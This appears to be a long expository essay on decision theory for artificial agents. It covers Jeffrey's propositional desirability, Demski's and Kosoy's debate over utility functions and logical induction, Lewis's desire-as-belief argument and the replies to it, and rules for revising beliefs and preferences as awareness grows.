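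Savage can separate such agents because he lets them bet. One can offer them a prize and ask whether they would rather win it if the water is warm or if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey excludes these bets unless the agent thinks they could really occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the resulting lack of uniqueness may be one of the main reasons economists, who tend to trust only what choices reveal, have largely ignored his theory. The philosopher James Joyce restores uniqueness by adding conditions on which propositions the agent finds more probable, and Bradley does so by adding "if" statements to the algebra. The numbers are also unique, apart from the zero and the unit, if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

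A designer who infers values from choices faces this problem, just as a program couldn't distinguish a suspicious judge from one who would rather not see errors. Writing down an agent's credences directly avoids the problem.

### Acts as evidence

Treating acts as propositions has an awkward result. Broome describes a game in which you and your twin each choose to be nice or nasty. You each get 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets 0. The two of you think alike, so suppose there is a 90% chance that you choose the same. The desirability of being nice is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and that of being nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

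Jeffrey's theory therefore seems to recommend being nice. But your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and being nasty earns you more whatever your twin does. Most people who have considered such cases think that a self-interested player should be nasty, and that the theory mistakenly treats evidence for a good result as a cause of one.

Broome responds by reading the theory as an account of what is good, not of what to do. The theory correctly implies that learning you were going to be nice would be good news. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly separates the framework from the rule for choosing. An agent can assign credences and desirabilities to propositions, then choose by calculating what its act would cause. Some philosophers doubt that an agent can sensibly assign probabilities to its own acts while deciding between them, though others think that deliberation often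 requires doing so.

### Demski's case for starting from the agent

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses Jeffrey's theory to reject all three tenets of reductive utility. Demski starts with what the agent can think about rather than the universe. Tables and quarks have the same standing in this approach, because the agent infers both from experience. A world would be a proposition specific enough to settle everything, but the agent doesn't need any such propositions, and it has none if its algebra of propositions is atomless.

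One can still reconstruct worlds mathematically, as infinite, consistent lists of propositions that answer every question the algebra can express. But Demski claims that the agent never has to value those lists. It values "the water is warm" directly, and values more specific propositions when it has a reason to consider them. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

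Suppose the tank controller assigns a desirability of 1 to "the water is warm" and 0 to "the water is cold". It can keep those values when it learns quantum physics. The new physics adds propositions about quantum fields, and the averaging rule requires their desirabilities to fit with the old ones. If some state of the fields makes warm water 90% likely, and the controller cares about nothing else, that state has a desirability of 0.9.

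To get the figure of 90%, the controller still has to know how quantum fields relate to warm water. De Blanc's agent needed this kind of translation to calculate its utilities. Here the translation is part of the agent's beliefs, so the agent can correct it as it learns.

The theory also has room for moral uncertainty, which reductive utility ruled out. Jeffrey's algebra can contain "the worst off have a stronger claim" as a proposition that no description of atoms settles. The budget agent could divide "fund the first programme" into two parts according to which moral view is right. The averaging rule then gives the programme a desirability equal to its expected choiceworthiness. The agent can have this doubt without an answer hidden anywhere in the physical world. But the two views' scores must already be on one scale, and the agent still doesn't know what would count as evidence for either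 view. (Making desirability itself a belief about goodness would run into Lewis's theorem.)

### A button that can always wait

Demski argues against the third tenet, that utility must be computable, with the example of a task that has no deadline. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it pushes a button, no matter which day, and −10 if it never does. On any given day, it loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but if it waits every day, it gets −10.

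We can write a complete world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and 0 on every other day. A program that calculates the utility can look for a 1 and print 10 when it finds one. If the string is all zeros, the program searches forever, because after any number of zeros the next digit could still be a 1. So the utility function is not computable, and reductive utility rules out this preference even though it can be stated in one sentence.

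Worlds could be written differently so that the program has to read only one digit, for example by having the first digit record whether the agent ever pushes the button. Demski replied to this kind of suggestion that some strings, such as a 1 followed by zeros forever, would then describe no possible world. No program could rule out such a string by reading finitely many digits.

An agent that values propositions needs only a credence in "I will push the button some day". In Demski's example, it starts with a credence of 1/2 that it will never push, 1/4 that it will push on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The credence that it will ever push, and with it the desirability of its situation, falls with each day of waiting:

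| Days without a push | Credence that it will ever push | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Each row of the table can be calculated with one line of arithmetic, even though no program can calculate the utility of every complete world. Pushing the button is worth 10, more than any number in the table, so the agent pushes it immediately. Demski uses this example only to illustrate how an agent can update such a preference consistently. It doesn't resolve the harder question of how an agent should reason about its own future choices.

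### Expectations that are hard to exploit

An agent that obeyed every rule of probability would have to give two logically equivalent statements the same credence, even if proving them equivalent would take a thousand years. Demski therefore prefers to base the theory on *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to statements that the agent hasn't had time to prove or refute.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats an agent's credences as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose the agent prices a statement at 50 cents and its negation at 60 cents. A trader can sell it one share in each, collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whichever is true. If the agent never corrected its prices, the trader could repeat this forever. A *logical inductor* is a computable process for setting prices that no polynomial-time trading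 strategy (roughly, one that a computer can carry out efficiently) can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

The condition allows mistakes such as the 10 cents of free profit today, as long as no efficient trader can keep making money indefinitely. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the theorem that makes the idea usable: whatever process supplies the agent with proofs over time, some computable sequence of prices meets the condition. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that an agent using such prices learns patterns long before it could check each case. For statements whose truth looks random, such as claims about distant digits of π, it learns how often they are true.

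Demski proposes treating value the same way. The agent has an estimate of how good things will be given each proposition, rather than a utility function. It may revise these estimates in any way that isn't too easy to exploit. Evidence could take many forms, including a person's judgement that some abstract state of affairs is bad.

The button example shows a drawback of this freedom. Suppose the value of pushing the button doubles with each day of delay, from 10 to 20 to 40, while never pushing it is still worth −10. If the agent has a credence of 0.9 that it will push eventually, waiting on the first day is worth at least 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17, so it waits. On the second day, pushing is worth 20 and waiting is worth at least 35, so it waits again. As long as its credence stays at 0.9, it waits every day.

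The agent in the table would have lost confidence as the days passed. A logical inductor might not, because its credences aren't guaranteed to become correct for statements that no computation can settle, and "I will push the button some day", which no single day refutes, can be one of these. Demski accepts that a logical inductor could put off pushing the button forever while consistently believing that it will push it some day. Demski counts this as an alignment problem if people would object to it, and asks what kind of feedback could correct it, but doesn't answer that question in the essay.

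### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy, whose review of the essay named the three difficulties, agrees that the problem of ontology is real but thinks Jeffrey's theory offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent states its propositions and how desirabilities change with observations. It would also need a proof of some result about how well the resulting agent performs. Demski hopes that logical induction can provide all this, but Kosoy replies that nobody has shown that it can.

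The objection about language is strong. An agent may be certain that its corridor has four places. It then thinks that "one step from the right end but not two from the left" is impossible, and Jeffrey's theory assigns no value to impossible propositions. If the agent learns that there are five places, the proposition is true of the fourth, but the agent has no value for it. The averaging rule doesn't supply one, because the agent's old judgements covered only cases in which both descriptions held. De Blanc's method at least produces a value here.

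Other writers have partly answered the objection about evidence. In the simplest case, the agent learns which part of a proposition is true. If the donor learns that any nets will arrive early, the value of "the charity delivers the nets" rises from 6 to 12. Jeffrey also had a rule for uncertain evidence, under which the agent changes its credences in the parts and leaves everything else within each part unchanged. A report that makes early and late delivery equally likely would raise the value to 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) develops models of preference change by analogy with this rule. But the donor calculations keep the 12 and the 4 fixed. If an argument persuades the donor that late nets are worth more than 4, the averaging rule updates the values of other propositions, but it doesn't determine whether the argument should have persuaded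 the donor.

Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions. It is often better to understand the simplest case first, and nobody yet understands agents with computable utility functions very well. Uncomputable ones can also leave an agent with no best plan. For example, if the payoff for pushing the button doubles every day, pushing it on any given day is worse than pushing it on the next. Demski would allow uncomputable functions to avoid ruling out preferences that people may really have. He would require only that the agent's losses stay limited, though he had not tested whether this works. A designer could get nearly everything in the button example by rewarding a push within the first million days, which a program can check.

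Kosoy's most technical objection is that Demski chose convenient credences. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random at the start, flipping a coin for each bit, and the button goes down on day $n$ if the program halts after exactly $n$ steps. Anyone can calculate the chance of the button going down within the first thousand days by running the possible programs for a thousand steps. But the chance that the button *ever* goes down is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute.

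If we call this probability $\Omega$, payoffs of 10 and −10 give the situation a desirability of $20\Omega-10$. An agent that can exchange the situation for a guaranteed 4 should keep the gamble if $\Omega$ is above 0.7. The agent can compute a total that rises towards $\Omega$ as it runs more programs for longer. If $\Omega$ is 0.72, the total eventually passes 0.7 and the agent knows to keep the gamble. If $\Omega$ is 0.68, the total never reaches 0.7, and the agent can't tell from it whether to keep waiting.

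The example shows that computable beliefs about each day aren't enough to make the expectations computable. The first button still supports Demski's narrower claim that an agent can sometimes have computable expectations even though its utility function is uncomputable. Kosoy asks how often that happens, but neither of them answers the question.

The agent needs $\Omega$ only if its credence in "the button goes down some day" must equal the sum of its credences for each day. Demski's possible solution is to drop this requirement, because it involves infinitely many beliefs and an agent can only ever check finitely many. The agent could then set that credence at 0.9, for example, without making any finite set of its beliefs inconsistent. Bolker's theorem doesn't allow this because its continuity condition covers infinite chains of propositions, so Demski needs a weaker version of the theory.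 Without the requirement, the agent can always calculate a desirability, but the result may be wrong, and the agent may never find out.

### Three arguments in one

Demski later wrote, in reply to a reader, that the essay had presented a false dichotomy for illustration and had combined three separate points. The first is that an agent can have beliefs about events without having any worlds. The second is that it can value events in the same way. The third is that uncomputable utility functions look less strange if one starts from expectations about events.

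Kosoy's example of the random program counts against only the third point. A designer could insist on computable utilities and still let the tank controller value warm water directly, which is all the example from physics requires. Kosoy also argues that one can keep utility functions and solve the ontology problem by changing what they are defined over. In an exchange about the essay, Kosoy suggested using everyday concepts, such as a model of what a person is. Demski replied that people don't have one fixed set of concepts. They move between ways of thinking that are largely about different things, and reconciling the values in each may take endless philosophical work. Kosoy thought this showed only that people's preferences are partly incoherent and change over time.

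Of the three difficulties, Jeffrey's theory helps most with a change in physics, provided that the agent's old propositions still make sense and it can work out how they relate to the new ones. In the corridor example, the old propositions stop being precise enough. The theory also lets the agent represent its moral uncertainty, but the agent might never be able to resolve it, like the agent with the sealed coin.

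Jeffrey's theory makes it easy to state a goal when the agent can't see its rewards. The donor can value "the nets saved a child" whether or not any observation would reveal it. The bodyguard robot can value "my client is alive" after its own destruction, which it couldn't do when its rewards depended on its future observations. But wanting something to be true doesn't help the agent find out whether it is. With two buttons and a blank screen, Jeffrey's agent still can't learn which one to press. Kosoy excluded values that no experiment could measure to guarantee that an agent could learn. Jeffrey's theory allows those values but doesn't provide that guarantee.

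## Whether desire can be treated as a belief about what is good

Jeffrey's theory lets the budget agent treat "the worst off have a stronger claim" as a proposition that may be true. A designer might go further and give the agent no separate values. The agent would form beliefs about what is good and want each thing exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. If an argument raised its credence that a programme is good from 0.5 to 0.9, its desire for the programme would also rise to 0.9.

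In *Desire as belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis argued that no agent can always match its desires to its beliefs about what is good and also update its credences in the standard way. Lewis was defending David Hume's view that only desires move us to act. An opponent might object with the case of a department that must hire either Neiss, your agreeable old friend, or Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, so a belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replied that you also have a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate. But the opponent can still hold that a rational person's desires always match their beliefs about what is good.

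Lewis stated this view in the terms of Jeffrey's theory. Let $A^\circ$ be the proposition that $A$ is good. According to the *desire-as-belief thesis*,

$$V(A)=P(A^\circ)$$

for every proposition $A$ and every rational agent. Desirability here runs from 0 to 1, and each thing is simply good or not good.

### How the contradiction arises

The argument needs one more assumption, *Invariance*: learning $A$ does not change how desirable $A$ is. This means that $V_A(A)=V(A)$, where $V$ and $V_A$ are the agent's desirabilities before and after it learns $A$.

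There is good reason to accept this, because the averaging rule weights the ways in which $A$ could be true by their credences given $A$, and learning $A$ doesn't change those weights. So $V(A)$ can change only if the value of some completely specific possibility changes. Lewis thought this couldn't happen, because a completely specific possibility already includes an answer to the question of what is good. He imagined a possibility in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer forever. That possibility counts as good, however sure we are that pain is really bad. Our certainty affects only how much credence we give it.

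If the thesis holds both before and after the agent learns $A$, then

$$P(A^\circ)=V(A)=V_A(A)=P(A^\circ\mid A).$$

The agent's credence that $A$ is good must therefore be the same before and after it learns that $A$ is true. That is, $A$ and $A^\circ$ must be probabilistically independent, and must remain so whatever else the agent learns.

Lewis found a simple way to break the independence in *Desire as belief II* (1996). Suppose a board has to approve the budget agent's first programme. Let $A$ be "the board approves the programme" and $A^\circ$ be "it would be good for the board to approve it". The agent starts with a credence of 1/2 in each, and they are independent. Then a reliable insider remarks that this board turns down only good programmes. That amounts to "$A$ or $A^\circ$", so it rules out one of the four possibilities and leaves the other three equally likely:

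| | Credence before the remark | Credence after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| The board approves, and approval is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The board approves, and approval is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The board refuses, and approval would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The board refuses, and approval would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The agent's credence that approval is good is now 2/3, so according to the thesis the agent should want approval to degree 2/3. But its credence that approval is good, given that the board approves, is still 1/2. If the board approves, the agent's desire has to drop from 2/3 to 1/2, which violates Invariance.

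The argument works whenever the agent gives all four possibilities some credence. Requiring only a rough match between desire and belief doesn't avoid the problem either. If the agent had started with a credence of 0.01 in approval, the remark would have raised its credence that approval is good to 0.99, while its credence that approval is good given approval would have stayed at 1/2.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, doubts that an agent can learn every proposition on its own, without learning anything else. Perhaps nobody ever learns exactly "$A$ or $A^\circ$". But an agent who hears the insider's remark comes close, and a designer can't ensure that an agent gets only convenient evidence.

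### Expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that desire should match expected goodness. Let $G_i$ be the proposition that the world is good to degree $i$. According to the *desire-as-expectation thesis*,

$$V(A)=\sum_i i\,P(G_i\mid A).$$

Suppose the world is good to degree 1 if the board approves a good programme and to degree 0 if it approves a bad one. The desirability of approval is then 1/2 before the remark, after the remark and after the approval. The remark made the agent more confident that the programme is good, but only because the board might refuse the programme. If the board approves, the remark is true whether or not the programme is good, so it gives no information about the programme's merits.

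*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) shows that Broome's formula is just Jeffrey's averaging rule applied to levels of goodness. The formula avoids the contradiction because it no longer matches the desire for $A$ with the credence in a separate proposition, "$A$ is good".

Except in trivial cases, there is no other proposition with a fixed meaning in which the agent's credence always equals the expectation. With two levels of goodness, the expectation is $P(G\mid A)$, where $G$ is "the world is good". If the agent's credence in a proposition $X$ equals this now, learning "$A$ or $X$" raises its credence in $X$ but leaves $P(G\mid A)$ unchanged. The trivial cases include those where the agent is already certain of "$A$ or $X$".

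This matters for Campbell's defence of the original thesis in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017). Campbell argues that if the thesis is true, the credence that $A$ is good must be the conditional credence that something good happens, given $A$. Independence then can't fail, and the agent's credence that approval is good would be 1/2 after the remark, not 2/3. Campbell admits that Lewis could reply with his earlier result that no proposition's credence can always equal a conditional credence, but considers that result controversial. If Lewis's result is correct, "$A$ is good" can't be an ordinary proposition for which the agent collects evidence.

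Lewis had little objection to the formula $V(A)=P(G\mid A)$ if $G$ says that something objectively good happens. According to Campbell, Lewis thought this was the wrong kind of opposition to Hume, because it would give all rational agents the same ultimate desire. A designer may want that, provided that someone can say what $G$ is. Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* shows that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. So the thesis, though consistent with decision theory, may still conflict with other claims we want to make about desire.

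### If "good" changes its reference

Lewis's argument assumes that "$A$ is good" always stands for the same proposition. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) points out that "good" might work more like "here", which refers to different places depending on where the speaker is. When the insider's remark changes the agent's credences, "approval is good" could then stand for a different proposition, one with a credence of 1/2.

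Lewis had seen this possibility and thought it made things too easy, because one can almost always find some proposition with the right credence, and that is no reason to think it is about goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that some established ethical theories do provide a reason. One kind of subjectivism holds that "$A$ is good" means that the speaker approves of $A$, so its meaning depends on who is speaking. A common objection is that two people who argue about whether something is good would then only be reporting their own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit answer that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in attitudes is a sign that at least one of them has made a mistake.

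That answer is less convincing for an artificial agent, whose mind may not work like ours. If "approval is good" means that the agent itself approves, the agent can settle the question by examining its own attitudes, even if its designer got those attitudes wrong.

Hájek and Pettit also discuss the word "right", which many consequentialists apply to the act with the highest expected goodness according to the agent's credences. The right act then depends on the agent's evidence, although what is good does not. This view gives the agent something outside itself to investigate, but makes its desires depend on expected goodness, much as Broome's theory does.

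### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "good" fixed and limit the evidence instead. They describe each possibility as a pair of states, one factual and one evaluative, where the evaluative state settles what is good. Suppose the agent's credence in every pair is the product of its credences in the two states. Purely factual evidence then never changes its beliefs about values. If $A$ is purely factual and $A^\circ$ purely evaluative, both the thesis and Invariance hold before and after any factual evidence.

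The agent can therefore learn that the board has approved the programme. But learning what the insider said would break the pattern, because the remark connects the board's decision with the programme's merits. Bradley and List see no reason to insist on Invariance after such a remark. If the truth of $A$ is evidence about whether $A$ is good, learning $A$ should be able to change how the agent evaluates $A$.

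They give the example of a poor sprinter but good high-jumper who hopes that the correct way to score a decathlon favours high-jumpers. If this person is going to do unexpectedly well in the sprint, they may hope for the opposite. An agent that evaluates moral possibilities in this way could similarly hope that whatever is likely to happen is good.

Bradley and List show that the thesis isn't contradictory in every interesting case. But their consistent case is of little use to a designer who wants an agent to learn values by observation. A panel's verdict is a fact, as is everything else people say or do. If the agent's prior keeps facts and values independent, none of these facts can change its credences about values, and the agent is in the same position as the one with the sealed coin. A prior that lets the agent learn from people must contain the correlations between facts and values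 that bring back Lewis's conflict.

### Wanting what one already has

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance altogether. A tautology such as "$A$ or not $A$" is certain already, so learning it is no news. Jeffrey therefore set its desirability at 0, whatever the agent believes. The averaging rule then gives

$$P(A)V(A)+P(\text{not }A)V(\text{not }A)=0.$$

Suppose $A$ has a credence of 1/2 and a desirability of 2, so "not $A$" has a desirability of −2. If the credence in $A$ rises to 0.9 and the gap between the two desirabilities stays at 4, the desirabilities become 0.4 and −3.6. When the agent is certain of $A$, the desirability of $A$ is 0.

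This makes sense if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day won't be excited to hear that they will, but would be devastated to hear that they won't. It also fits economists' habit of measuring desire by what people would give up to get something, since people don't give up anything to get what they already have.

Whether this refutes Invariance depends on the choice of scale. If we fix the values of complete possibilities and let the value of the tautology change with the agent's beliefs, as in the argument that Williams sets out, then Invariance follows. Stefánsson's *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014) acknowledges that Jeffrey himself accepted a thesis that implies Invariance. At any one time the two scales differ only by a constant, so they rank all options the same way.

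Bradley and Stefánsson also have an argument against the simple thesis that doesn't involve Invariance. Suppose you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who both fall overboard. You are 95% sure that saving Ann would be good, and equally sure about Bob. You also think saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one. This means you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. According to the thesis, the desirability of saving Ann is 0.95, so the desirability of saving both should be about 1.9. But the desirability of saving both also has to equal a credence, and no credence is above 1. If six friends fell overboard and saving all six were six times as desirable as saving one, the thesis would imply that you could be at most 1/6 confident that saving any particular friend would be good.

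The simple thesis fails here because it confuses how sure you are that something is good with how good it is. To fix this, one can allow degrees of goodness:

$$V(A)=\sum_i i\,P(A\text{ is good to degree }i).$$

If you are certain that saving one friend is good to degree 10 and saving both is good to degree 20, their desirabilities are 10 and 20.

This version still has a problem on Jeffrey's scale. Once you know that Ann is safe, the desirability of her rescue is 0. If "good to degree 10" kept its meaning, you would have to conclude that her rescue was neither good nor bad. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore let such phrases apply to different possibilities as your beliefs change, though the ranking of the possibilities can stay the same. They make the same change to Broome's thesis and argue that both theses are then consistent with Jeffrey's theory.

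It is simpler for a designer to choose a zero once, keep the levels of goodness fixed and use Broome's formula than to use these moving labels. Fixing the zero doesn't affect the agent's choices, because they depend only on differences in value. With the levels fixed, the agent's evidence about goodness concerns the same propositions from one day to the next. The designer only has to give up the idea that the desirability of each $A$ will always match the agent's beliefs about some fixed proposition, "$A$ is good".

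### Choosing instead of hoping

Suppose that, instead of waiting for the board's decision, the agent can get the programme approved itself without affecting its merits. After the insider's remark, the programme is good with probability 2/3, so the expected goodness of getting it approved is also 2/3. If the agent then learns that the board has already approved it, both the probability and the expected goodness fall to 1/2. Here desire and belief match at every stage, and Invariance fails for a good reason, because this board's decision is evidence about the programme.

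Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek proposed this kind of escape from Lewis's contradiction in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997). They used causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about. Williams replies that the contradiction returns in two common versions of causal decision theory. For one version, the argument considers an agent that knows all the objective chances, including a chance strictly between 0 and 1 that $A$ is good. For the other, it considers an agent that knows how outcomes depend on its acts but is still unsure whether $A$ is good.

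A designer could reject both assumptions. The idea that a moral truth has a chance of 0.5 is odd, and a full account of what an act would bring about could include how good the results would be. Williams accepts that the argument can't be stated in a third version of causal decision theory, but objects to that version on other grounds. In any case, the example of Ann and Bob also counts against a causal thesis with only two levels of goodness, so the causal version needs degrees of goodness too.

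### Why moral realism is not at stake

Graham Oddie thought that Lewis's result, if sound, would come about as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value. But the proof doesn't depend on goodness being objective. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, $A^\circ$ could just as well mean "$A$ would satisfy my considered desires".

For an AI assistant, $A^\circ$ might be "the user would endorse $A$ after a year of reflection". This is a claim about psychology, so someone who denies that there are moral facts can accept it. If the assistant starts with independent credences of 1/2 in $A$ and $A^\circ$ and then learns that at least one of them is true, it ends up with the same 2/3 and 1/2 as before. A subjectivist who wants the assistant's desires to match its credences about endorsement therefore has the same problem as a realist.

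Both can also use the same solution. In Broome's formula, the levels of goodness can depend on objective moral facts or on what people desire. Even a follower of Hume can accept that rational people's desires match their beliefs about what is good, as long as this is a standard people can fail to meet and not a claim that some beliefs are desires.

More recent work has taken up that second claim. *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (McCormack, 2023) discusses the view of the philosopher Alex Gregory, who argued in several works between 2017 and 2021 that desires are a kind of normative belief. This theory of what desires are could be true even if Lewis's equation between degrees of desire and credences does not hold.

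### Wanting something less than one thinks it is worth

A designer could also loosen the connection between goodness and desire. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) argues that people who are unsure about morality should ask how much they would want each option if a given theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. On this view, they should then average those desires, weighting each by their credence in the corresponding theory.

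Makins describes a lottery winner who has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial moral view and 0.6 in a view that gives special weight to family. On the impartial view, a gift to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and a gift to relatives scores 10. On the other view, they score 40 and 60. The expected scores are 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives, so the less likely view determines the choice. But suppose the winner would desire the charity gift to degree 70 and the family gift to degree 20 if the impartial view were true, and to degrees 20 and 60 if the other view were true. Weighted by the same credences, these desires average 40 for the charity and 44 for the relatives, so the winner would give the money to the relatives.

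Nissan-Rozen's *Is Value Under Hypothesis Value?* (2018) similarly denies that a rational agent must value an option at $x$ when it supposes that the option's moral value is $x$. This seems reasonable for people, who care about things besides morality and can report how much they would want something. An artificial agent has no such desires until someone specifies them. If its designer enters a value of 70 where the impartial view assigns 1,000, the designer has made the comparison between theories that Makins hoped to avoid. The agent could also become certain that an option is far better than the alternatives and still want it only slightly more.

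### What could count as evidence

An agent can coherently learn what is good and then want it if it has credences in fixed hypotheses that rate the goodness of each outcome on one scale, and values its options by their expected goodness. The budget agent had credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in its two moral views, whose scores were already on a common scale, and it preferred the first programme by an expected score of 80 to 68.

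Now suppose a panel endorses the second view, and the agent's prior says that a panel endorses the correct view 80% of the time. The agent's credence in the second view rises to

$$\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2}\approx0.73.$$

The expected scores become about 64 and 75, so the agent now prefers the second programme. Its desires changed because its beliefs about value changed, and this did not require its desire for a programme to equal its credence that the programme is good.

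The panel's verdict changes the agent's credence only because of the 80% figure. If the panel were equally likely to endorse either view, regardless of which was correct, the credence would stay at 0.4. An observation is therefore evidence about goodness only if the agent expects it to turn out differently under different moral hypotheses. Neither moral view in the example implies anything about how a panel will vote, so the designer has to supply that connection.

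The agent's own choices are a poor source of such evidence, even if they are correlated with what is good. Suppose the agent is well trained and knows that 80% of the options it chooses are good, compared with half of all options. If it puts "I choose this option" into Broome's formula, every option looks 80% likely to be good, given that the agent chooses it. The agent would then have no reason to prefer one option to another, however much it had learned from the panel. It should instead decide using the credences about value it had before the choice, and ask what each option would bring about.

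## Extending preferences when new possibilities come to light

The panel could change the budget agent's mind only because both moral views were already among the agent's hypotheses. Ordinary updating shifts credence among possibilities the agent started with, and often rules some out. An agent whose understanding of the world is changing also comes to consider possibilities or distinctions it had not considered before, which is called *awareness growth*.

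Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use a trip to the cinema to distinguish two kinds of growing awareness. Someone thinks that tonight's film is either French or German, and either a thriller or a comedy. If it then occurs to them that the film could be a drama, that is *expansion*, because a drama is a new outcome that excludes the old ones. If it occurs to them instead that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, that is *refinement*, because each old outcome splits into finer ones. In both cases the old possibilities still make sense, and the agent only has to fit new ones in beside or inside them, whereas de Blanc's translation dealt with a complete change of states.

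### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.4 in a dry day, and then hears of snow for the first time. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes that the ratio of the old credences should stay the same. If the agent gives snow a credence of 0.2, it splits the remaining 0.8 three to two, so rain gets 0.48 and a dry day 0.32. The name fits because ordinary Bayesian updating reverses the change. If the agent later rules out snow, its credences return to 0.6 and 0.4.

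Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility at every level of awareness, and they link the levels with two further conditions:

- Invariant risk preferences: the agent's ranking of lotteries over the old outcomes doesn't change.
- Awareness consistency: if two acts have the same results in all the new states, the agent ranks them as it did before it knew of those states.

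Two bets show why awareness consistency preserves the ratio between the agent's credences. One pays 2 units of utility if it rains, and the other pays 3 if it is dry. With credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather, the agent values them equally, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. Suppose the agent then becomes aware that it could snow, in which case both bets pay nothing. Awareness consistency requires the bets to remain equally good, so the agent's credence in rain must still be 1.5 times its credence in dry weather.

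In their model, a state lists the outcome of every available act, so two acts and two outcomes make four states. Discovering a third outcome makes nine, which is expansion. Discovering a third act instead makes eight, which is refinement, because each old state becomes a pair. A similar theorem covers links between acts and outcomes that the agent had thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about bowls and about fever, but they gave zero credence to a connection between them, and ordinary updating can't raise a credence of zero.

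The theory doesn't determine the 0.2 for snow. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either, and that an observer works out both from the agent's preferences. This is a fair answer for an economist observing a person, but a designer has no preferences to observe until the agent has some way of forming them.

Bradley defends much the same rule for propositions and applies it to value as well as belief. When new prospects exclude the old ones, the agent should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". Suppose the donor would rather the charity gave out nets than schoolbooks, and then learns that it might give out cash. The donor should still prefer nets on the supposition that the charity gives out nets or schoolbooks. The rule is stricter for refinement, where new prospects subdivide the old ones, because the agent's credences in the old prospects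 shouldn't change at all. An agent with a credence of 0.2 in a cold, cloudy day who starts to think about humidity should keep that credence and only divide it between cold, cloudy days that are humid and those that aren't.

### When the ratios ought to change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner enter a friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. Suppose the observer's credence is 0.8 that the partner and the friend are having an affair and 0.2 that they are just friends. Someone else then points out that the pair might be planning a surprise birthday party. Sensible new credences might be 0.4 for an affair, 0.5 for friends planning a party and 0.1 for friends not planning one. The odds of an affair against friendship, with or without a party, were four to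 one and are now two to three.

A defender of the rule could say that "they are just friends" now expresses a different proposition, so no ratio between old propositions has changed. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this defence is ad hoc and robs the rule of most of its interest. Another defence is that awareness grows first, leaving the ratios intact, and ordinary learning then changes them. But the person observes nothing new after hearing about the party, so it is hard to say what prompts the second step.

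A more promising defence is to weaken the rule. Perhaps agents should keep their old credences conditional on the old range of possibilities, a principle that Steele and Stefánsson call *Awareness Rigidity*. For example, given that there is no party, the odds of an affair are still four to one. But the principle fails for refinement. Suppose the filmgoer gives thrillers and comedies a credence of 0.5 each before thinking about the dialogue. On considering it, the filmgoer thinks easy dialogue 80% likely, because the cinema's owner is simple-minded. If 70% of films with easy dialogue are thrillers, and 30% of those with hard dialogue, the credence in a thriller should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The old range of possibilities still covers everything, so the weaker rule would hold the credence at 0.5.

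One could object that the filmgoer knew about the owner all along and is only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the filmgoer couldn't have made the inference without the thought about dialogue. They leave open whether the weaker rule holds for expansion, and they keep the original rule for discoveries irrelevant to the comparison.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* describes two cases that are harder to answer because they start from identical probabilities. In the first, a guest hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it must be either the landlord or Bob, the only tenant the guest knows of. Then it occurs to the guest that there could be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to see a coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, but then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge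 instead.

| | Old credences | Sensible new credences (for example) | Ratio that stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, another tenant 0.2 | Landlord to Bob |
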